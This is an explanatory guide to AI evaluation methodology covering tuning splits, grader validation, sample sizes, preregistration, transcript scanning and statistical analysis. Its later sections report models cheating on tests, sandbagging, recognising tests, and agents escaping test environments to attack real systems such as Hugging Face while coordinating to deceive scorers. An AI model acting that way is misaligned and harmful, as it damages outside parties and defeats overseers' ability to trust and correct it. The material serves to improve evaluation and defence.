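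AISI treats elicitation as an experiment, with a baseline, a pilot study and a chosen method of analysis. Its researchers report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, which saves colleagues from repeating the failures. Evaluators also need to guard against overfitting, which happens when they adjust the protocol to suit quirks of particular test items.

Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly whichever prompt it gets. The prompts are equally good, but their scores will differ by chance, and the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 50%, so an evaluator who reported 59% would overstate the model's accuracy by about nine points.

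The usual protection is to choose the settings on one set of items and report the result on another. NAAIMES, whose guidance came out in July 2026, suggests dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the model's responses |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Choosing prompts, settings and tools |
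| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | Producing the reported result after tuning ends |

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. NAAIMES calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Variants of an item should stay in the same set, because otherwise the evaluator has in effect already seen part of the evaluation set.

The percentages are only a rule of thumb. According to a footnote in the guidance, the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark doesn't need to use 70% of it for tuning. With 10,000 items, a few hundred might be enough to choose between prompts, and the rest could make the reported result more precise. But if a benchmark has only 100 items, the suggested split leaves just 20 to 30 for the result, and the evaluator may do better to tune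 on a different benchmark of the same kind or to write more items.

### Validating a model used as a grader

When answers have no fixed form, evaluators often use a language model to grade them. How well this works depends on the task, so success on one task is weak evidence that a grader will work on another. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model grader agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers to factual questions. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between a grader's scores and the average scores of three human raters was 0.575 for image generation, but only 0.171 for writing outreach messages and 0.156 for inventing acronyms.

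A grader can also favor some models over others. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that the grader gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85, compared with 3.52 from the human raters. For Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The grader therefore put GPT ahead by 0.29 points, more than twice the human raters' margin of 0.12.

To check a grader, people should score a random sample of the same answers using the same rubric, without seeing the grader's scores or knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample should cover every model and every kind of task in the comparison. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), for example, sampled 198 answers across all its topics and user attributes and collected three human ratings of each. The grader agreed with the average human rating better than the humans agreed with each other. But averaging three ratings removes some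 of their noise, so this does not show that the grader was better than a person. A fair test would compare both the grader and one human rater with the average of the other humans.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates why people should not know which version they are scoring. In its invented example, a student tests whether a "plain-writing" mode improves an application. The grader prefers long answers and the new mode shortens them, so the grader finds no measurable benefit. The student then scores 15 random answers from each version blind, and correcting the grader's results with those scores shows that the mode helps.

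If answers are simply correct or incorrect, an evaluator can use the human labels to correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by two numbers. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the model's true accuracy and p is the share of answers the grader accepts, then on average:

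p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for the true accuracy gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones will give a model with 50% accuracy a score of 60%, and a model with 90% accuracy a score of 84%. The difference between the models shrinks from 40 points to 24. Putting 0.60 into the second formula recovers the first model's true accuracy of 50%.

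The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the grader's error rates are estimated. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about nine points either side of that 50%, no matter how many answers the grader scores. Halving the interval would take about four times as many labels. The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest, which is a reason to label answers from every model being compared.

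Evaluators can prevent some grading errors. When a grader compares two answers, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends repeating the comparison with the order swapped. If the preference changes, the evaluator should record a tie or ask a person. Providing a reference answer also helps, because the grader then relies less on its own knowledge.

The examples in a grader's prompt can also distort measured accuracy. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the mix of accepted and rejected examples that the grader saw. Showing mostly accepted examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while showing mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. The remedy is to balance the examples and average the scores over at least four different selections. Balancing removed the inflation, but the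 grader remained unreliable on individual answers, so human checks were still necessary.

### How many questions are enough

An evaluation with too few questions can easily miss a real difference between models. Statisticians use power analysis to work out beforehand how many questions an evaluation needs. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. The significance level is the probability of finding a difference when there is none.

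Miller gives a general formula for comparing models A and B on the same questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions and δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies from question to question. Each σ² measures how much a model's score varies between attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts. With one attempt per model, the expression in the middle brackets is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a question.

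The following example is invented. An evaluator expects model A to score 80% and model B to score 83%, and wants 80% power at the 5% significance level. The correlation between their scores on the same question is 0.5, because both models tend to find the same questions hard. For scores of 0 or 1, the variance is the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy:

Var(A) = 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.1600

Var(B) = 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411

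Cov(A, B) = 0.5 × √(0.1600 × 0.1411) = 0.07513

Var(difference) = 0.1600 + 0.1411 − 2 × 0.07513 = 0.1508

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1508 / 0.03² ≈ 1,316

The evaluator needs about 1,316 shared questions. (This is calculated from unrounded values; the rounded ones shown give a result one or two lower.) If each model answers different questions, the covariance disappears, the variance rises to 0.3011, and the evaluator needs about 2,626 questions per model. Sharing questions reduces the number needed because both models are right or both are wrong on about 85% of them, so the comparison depends on the other 15%. Model B alone is right on about 9% of the questions and model A alone on about 6%.

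The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage provide less information than ten about different passages, so a test that asks several questions about each passage needs more questions in total.

Detecting a smaller difference takes many more questions. If model B were expected to score 81% instead of 83%, the evaluator would need about 12,300 shared questions instead of 1,316. Raising power from 80% to 90% in the original example would increase the number only to about 1,762. The extra questions may be worthwhile when missing a difference would be dangerous, since a test with 80% power misses a real three-point difference one time in five.

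The three-way split can leave too few questions to reach these numbers. If only 20–30% of a benchmark is available for the reported result, getting 1,316 questions would require a benchmark of roughly 4,400 to 6,600 questions, and many benchmarks are far smaller. With 500 shared questions (the size of SWE-bench Verified) and the same variance as in the example, the smallest difference the evaluator could detect with 80% power would be about five points.

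Repeated attempts can partly compensate for a shortage of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The benefit is limited because repetition averages out the randomness between attempts but not the variation between questions.

Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software tool for these calculations, to run significance tests on a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance, and the largest of these three was 1.3 points. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to analyse the scores as if the models had answered different questions. Comparing the models question by question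 might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

### Preregistration

An evaluator who can easily try many protocols can find one that gives almost any result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this with anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, varying the models, prompts, questions and rules for handling outliers. Some versions showed strong anchoring similar to that of humans, some showed none and others showed the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results with a method that looked reasonable.

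Preregistration means recording the plan, with a date that others can verify, before collecting the results. Vaccaro's template and the one that Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, provide would have evaluators fix at least:

- the hypothesis and the main measure
- the exact model version, or a rule for choosing it
- the full text of the prompts, and all settings and limits
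- the items and how many there are
- the grader's version and prompt
- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
- the statistical test and how to interpret its result.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registering the experiment. Pilot work is legitimate, but readers should know if the registered prompt was chosen as the best of fifteen.

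*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is a strict example of fixing an experiment's design in advance. For each set of experiments, the researchers locked a file containing their predictions, the pass and fail criteria, the prompts and the grading programs. Their software stopped if the provider returned a different model from the one they had named. If they found a mistake after running an experiment, they left the original file unchanged so that anyone could see their first plan.

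One objection is that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can run it first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a favourable result, which increases the need for a record. That answers the claim that registration is unnecessary, but a dishonest researcher can still lie about when the work began.

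Thomas and colleagues offer a stronger protection: register the plan, then run it on the next suitable model released. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks in which the effect a researcher might want to find did not exist. In one, models had to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the peer-review task and 72.7% for the other.

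Some of those false effects may have been luck. In the second task, a model had to judge which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if it chose the later day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold about three times in ten. The protocol catches lucky results as well as manipulated ones, but the percentages do not show how often it would stop someone determined to manipulate the result.

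Developers can easily adopt a form of preregistration because they test a succession of models and can register a plan before the next one finishes training. NAAIMES likewise describes approving the experiments, and even drafts of the report, before an evaluator starts work with the model. Elicitation is harder to plan in advance because nobody can choose the best prompt for a model they have not yet used. Evaluators can address this by registering in stages. They first register the tuning method, its budget and when tuning will stop, and then register the final settings before opening the evaluation set.

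*PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step evaluation protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, allows the registration to stay private or go only to trusted reviewers. This would suit a developer whose test items are dangerous or confidential. In their checklist, Reuel and colleagues go further and ask the creators of a new evaluation to register its design in a publicly verifiable way before building it.

Evaluators may depart from their registered plan if they disclose and explain the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table that compares each registered analysis with the one its researchers carried out. They had planned to exclude empty responses, but in one analysis they counted GPT-5.2's empty responses as harmful omissions. The table also reports that under the original rule, five of the six models still showed a statistically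 significant effect, but GPT-5.2 did not.

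## Running the evaluation and reading what the model did

A sound protocol still gives a wrong result if the software that runs it has a bug. NAAIMES lists writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking its results, and debugging it as separate steps. Debugging deserves its own step because a faulty evaluation can finish normally and produce a plausible score.

### From a pilot to the main run

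The evaluator should keep the code, prompts, items and grading rules under version control, which saves every change, and label each result with the version that produced it. If someone later finds a bug in the grader, the evaluator will know which results to recompute. NAAIMES also asks evaluators who refine a protocol to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on results.

Before the main run, the evaluator should run a small pilot, perhaps five items with two attempts each for every model. The pilot is far too small to estimate accuracy, but it can expose faults. The evaluator should read every transcript (the full record of what the model received, wrote and did on one item) and check that the prompt arrived complete, the tools worked, the model had room to finish, and the grader read the right part of the answer. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, the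 evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment instead of trusting the configuration file.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the tools and any standing instructions. These may come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. The execution contains each response, tool call and error message, along with any reasoning the model wrote. The outputs are the final answer and the grader's rubric, input and verdict.

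The log should also record the exact model version, the provider, the settings and the limits on time and text. A label such as "latest" is not enough, because the provider may later attach it to a different model.

The evaluator also needs to write a rule, before the main run, for handling attempts that go wrong. The evaluator can reasonably repeat an attempt cut short by a provider's outage, but repeating only the attempts that the model failed would give it extra chances. Suppose a model solves 80% of the items it finishes, but 4% of requests time out. If the program counts the timeouts as failures, the score drops to 76.8%, an error larger than the three-point difference that took 1,316 questions to detect in the earlier example. A company choosing a provider may still want to count timeouts, since its customers would experience them too.

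### Faults that an average score hides

| Fault | Effect on the score | Signs in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An able model looks unable | The model declines, or drifts away from the task |
| Formatting error | A right answer counts as wrong | The answer is correct but in an unexpected place or notation |
| Badly served model | The provider's fault looks like the model's | Timeouts, or responses that stop in mid-sentence |
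| Missing or broken tool | The agent can't do the work | "Command not found", or the same failed call over and over |
| Broken item | No model can pass, or a model passes by doing nothing | Strong models all fail in the same way |
| Faulty grader | Errors in either direction | The verdict contradicts the rubric |

These faults can have large effects. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug led the nonprofit evaluator METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, one of its agent tests. Overly strict grading on another test, CORE-Bench, understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

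Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test on which an agent that did nothing succeeded 38% of the time. Using transcripts from 13 agents, they started with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. They gave language models each task's prompt, transcript, submitted answer and official answer, but not the result, and had them judge whether the submission deserved to pass. The researchers checked each question by hand.

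The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent. Eight gave ambiguous instructions to the model playing the customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The researchers scored each agent by the share of tasks it would solve five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

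Those two averages imply that agents scored about 1.6% on the 25 discarded tasks. Removing any 25 tasks that agents nearly always fail would roughly double the average, whether the tasks were broken or just hard. The conclusion that the benchmark understated the agents' ability therefore depends on the manual check. Another research group had independently found many of the same faults, which makes that check more credible.

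The same transcripts revealed a weakness that didn't show up in the scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### Reviewing transcripts at scale

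Nobody can read every transcript from a large evaluation, and a random sample will usually miss rare events. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a successful cheat, someone who reads 50 at random has a 14% chance of seeing one. They would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95% chance.

Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed) and several other organisations have published a procedure for this work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend that evaluators:

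1. define the purpose of the analysis
2. organise the logs in a database
3. explore them, partly by reading
4. refine the question into signs that someone can look for
5. build a scanner, an automated method of finding those signs
6. validate the scanner against human labels
7. analyse the results statistically.

In their example, agents scored surprisingly low on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that agents sometimes declined steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. They then searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the search missed clear cases because models refused in many different ways.

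They then wrote a scanner that used a language model to sort whole transcripts into four categories: the agent tried throughout, refused at some point but still made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused persistently. A yes-or-no label would have treated an agent that hesitated once the same as one that never started. In early trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, the scanner sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript.

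Dubois and colleagues also suggest choosing some transcripts because they look odd, such as successes that took very few steps, attempts that ended close to a limit, items with different results on repeated attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

CAISI built a similar system to search its old transcripts for cheating. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, starting with reviewers that flagged too much helped, because people could discard false alarms but could not recover cases the system missed. Giving the reviewers each task's intended solution made them much more reliable. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models and had each one cite the message that supported its finding.

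People still have to check the transcripts that a scanner flags. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain a cheat, and the scanner catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 27 real cases and about 100 false ones. Treating every flag as a cheat would overstate the number of cheats about fourfold, but reading 127 transcripts is much easier than reading 10,000. People should also read some transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise they can't tell how many cheats it misses.

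One objection to using a language model to check an evaluation is that someone then has to evaluate the checker. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. This is convincing for plain signs, such as a missing tool, but less convincing for subtle ones. Dubois and colleagues note that scanners detect explicit signs of cheating better than implicit ones.

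### Cheating on tasks

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its creators built it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguish two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds information during the test that reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task. Researchers also call cheating of this kind reward hacking. None of these terms implies that the model intends to deceive.

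They reported the results of CAISI's search in late 2025:

| Benchmark | What models did | Share of transcripts, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions to the puzzles online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code they had to fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without exploiting the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

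These figures are lower limits because people confirmed each reported case but the system may have missed others. They are also averages that hide differences between models. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and all five confirmed cases of passing the tests without a proper fix came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a rate of about 1% for that model and zero for the others. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few badly built tasks, so the high figure is partly due to the benchmark.

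Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so on most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. An evaluator who counts only successful cheats will learn how far the score is wrong, but may underestimate the model's tendency to cheat.

CAISI has since changed its tests. Its coding evaluations now run entirely offline, while its security evaluations let agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites. It also rewrote its rules. The old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up any further information, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download and inspect the program's source code. Under the new prompt, agents may do this but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability, and crashing the server by other means counts as failure. The clearer rules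 also reduced false alarms in transcript review.

AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), it used a language model to review the transcripts of its security tests. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not try consistently more or less often. AISI suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. It reads transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result and does not believe that cheating has inflated any of its published results. However, it acknowledges that faster model releases could leave less time for this reading.

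The security firm Gray Swan builds tests specifically to measure models' tendency to cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that the firm repeated each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

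Small differences in this ranking mean little, because the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's, partly because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. Gray Swan counted it as cheating when the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

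Cheating is easier to detect if the evaluator plants the opportunity for it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an existing benchmark's tasks, designed so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This removes the need for a human or model judge, but only for the planted shortcuts. The benchmark also varies how much information about the shortcut the prompt includes, to test whether a warning prevents only the kinds of cheating it describes.

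Agents that can see each other's work may also learn to cheat from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen any submissions. Evaluators should therefore give each agent a separate environment with no access to other agents' work, unless they want to measure teamwork.

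### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters if the model then behaves differently. A model might behave better than usual on a test of its tendencies, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that scoring too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer some incorrectly.

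A test can accidentally include clues that it is a test. AgentHarm measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and that researchers discovered this only later. Evaluators can look for such clues by reading pilot transcripts from the model's point of view. They can also scan responses for words such as "test", "scenario" or "roleplay" to see how often a model mentions that it might be in a test.

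A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and mentions this in a third of those cases. A perfect scan would find a mention in 20% of the transcripts, but half of the other 80% would also come from tests the model had recognised.

In AISI's work on cheating, models often took a forbidden action without discussing it in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. These findings do not measure awareness of being tested, but if written reasoning often leaves out a visible action, it is unlikely to be a complete record of what a model has noticed. Some kinds of training can also remove a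 subject from the written reasoning without changing the behaviour.

A better approach is to vary how realistic the situation looks and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic tried this after a mistake in its own testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Some of them attacked real systems, possibly because they believed nothing they did was real.

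In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. This is evidence against the idea that a mistaken belief that the situation was not real fully explained the behaviour. The evidence is limited because results from one transcript may not apply to others, and the model could have suspected that the edited version was also a test.

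A fuller experiment would use many pairs of tasks that differ only in the clues that they are tests, run each version repeatedly, and compare the rates of bad behaviour. A clear difference would show that the clues affect the model's behaviour. If there were no difference, the model might behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, or it might have recognised both versions as tests. Evaluators can partly separate these explanations by basing the realistic version on records of genuine use. Some doubt would remain, and it grows as models get better at noticing small clues.

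### Keeping a test from harming others

An evaluator who gives an agent tools is also responsible for what the agent does with them. This responsibility is greatest in security tests, where the evaluator may remove a model's safeguards and instruct it to attack something. People outside the test have not agreed to take part and may not know it is happening.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI confirmed in a blog post that two of its models had left a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The models did this to cheat on the evaluation. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking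 for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Cheating by a model can cause a security incident as well as an inaccurate score. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes such a case, using details from OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor its security.

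Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected. It called the actions misaligned but noted that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, did not hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop the task.

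According to The Next Web, one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. Anthropic also found that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which, unlike OpenAI's agents, never tried to coordinate with other agents.

Government testers have had similar problems. AISI misconfigured one security task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

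These cases show that evaluators need to block an agent's internet connection, not just tell it that it has no access. The evaluator should enforce the limits outside the model, test them before each run, and keep real credentials and valuable systems out of reach. When a partner builds the environment, the two organisations should agree in writing who is responsible for checking it. Whatever they agree, the developer should also check the environment itself, because the model it supplies may have no safeguards. Broken tasks also need fixing promptly, since an agent that cannot succeed by permitted means may keep trying prohibited ones.

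Evaluators also need monitoring that can stop an agent during a run, because reading transcripts afterwards cannot undo damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent internal tests. In tests that used its own containment tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. It did find that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the test environment.

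Blocking all internet access protects outsiders, but it makes some tests less realistic, because an agent that works on the web has to deal with pages that change, fail to load or present CAPTCHAs. An evaluator can recreate some of these conditions with saved copies of websites. If a test needs the live internet, the evaluator can restrict the agent to approved sites, as CAISI does in its security tests, and have a person ready to stop the run.

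## Analysing results

After checking the transcripts and fixing any faults, the evaluator has a table with a row for each attempt at each question. The average result only estimates the model's ability, because other questions, or new attempts at the same ones, would have given a different average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and variation between attempts at the same question "prediction noise".

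### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The standard error of a score estimates how much the score would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment with new questions of the same kind. To calculate it, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. If every answer is simply right or wrong, s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions, this becomes:

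SE = √[s(1 − s) / n]

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the evaluator repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

An evaluator who runs each question several times should average the attempts at each question before calculating the standard error. Miller warns against treating every attempt as a separate question, since ten attempts at each of 100 questions usually give less information than one attempt at each of 1,000. The standard error formula for right-or-wrong answers is also unsuitable for tests that give partial credit. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models had used it for such tests, which tends to make the confidence intervals too wide.

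The formula is also unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answered all 50 questions correctly would have a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. The *evalci* software from Chandrahas offers two intervals that avoid this problem, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. The Wilson interval for 50 correct answers out of 50 runs from about 93% to 100%.

The following example is invented. Models A and B answer the same 1,320 questions, close to the number that the sample-size formula gave for this case. A scores 80% and B scores 83%, and the correlation between their scores on the same question is 0.5. The standard errors are 1.10 points for A and 1.03 for B. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the three-point difference would be:

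SE = √(1.10² + 1.03²) ≈ 1.51 points

The 95% interval for B's lead would then run from just above zero to 6.0 points. Because the models answered the same questions, the evaluator can do better by subtracting A's score from B's on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. This paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models. The same result follows from the two standard errors and the correlation:

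SE = √(1.10² + 1.03² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.10 × 1.03) ≈ 1.07 points

The interval is now 0.9 to 5.1 points. Pairing has cut the error by nearly 30% without extra questions, but it requires the results for individual questions, or at least their correlation.

Comparing intervals is also safer than counting wins. In a hypothetical example from Miller, the model Dreadnought beats the model Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by about three points on each. Galleon wins only on MATH, by 2.5 points. But MATH has 5,000 questions, and Galleon's lead there is the only one of the three differences too large to attribute to chance.

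### Questions that share a source

Like the sample-size formula, these calculations assume independent questions, which several questions about one passage are not. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. Miller's formula for the clustered standard error starts with the ordinary one and adds a term for questions that share a cluster:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If a model tends to do well or badly on whole clusters, the products in the sum are mostly positive and the error grows. When every cluster has m questions and the correlation within clusters is ρ, the formula reduces to the ordinary error times √[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

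Suppose that the 1,320 questions in the example come in 330 groups of four, each about one passage, and that the differences between the models' scores have a correlation of 0.3 within a group. The multiplier is √1.9, or about 1.38. The standard error rises from 1.07 to 1.47 points, and the interval widens to between 0.1 and 5.9 points. The 1,320 questions give only as much information as about 695 independent questions would.

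Miller measured the effect of clustering on three real tests, using Anthropic's models:

| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages. Cluster size explains part of the variation, since DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only about three, but the correlations also appear to differ. If all clusters within a test were the same size, the ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM.

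These ratios apply to the score of a single model. The error in a comparison depends on the correlation between the differences in the two models' scores, which may be lower. A confusing passage that lowers both models' scores by the same number of points does not change the gap between them. An evaluator should therefore calculate the clustered error of the differences directly instead of using a ratio from another test.

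*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated tests with increasingly strong clustering, where clustered standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times the ordinary ones. Evaluators can also create clusters by rewording questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six versions of each question in two sets of tests, and treated each set's 180 prompts as 30 independent questions.

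### Several comparisons at once

An evaluator who makes ten independent comparisons between equally good models, each at the 5% significance level, has a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.5%.

Evaluators can apply the correction using z, the difference divided by its standard error. A single comparison at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96. In the example with clusters, z is 2.04, so B's lead is only just significant. If it was one of ten comparisons, the required z rises to 2.81, and the result falls well short. An evaluator who ignored the clusters would have calculated a z of almost exactly 2.81 and might have thought the result nearly conclusive.

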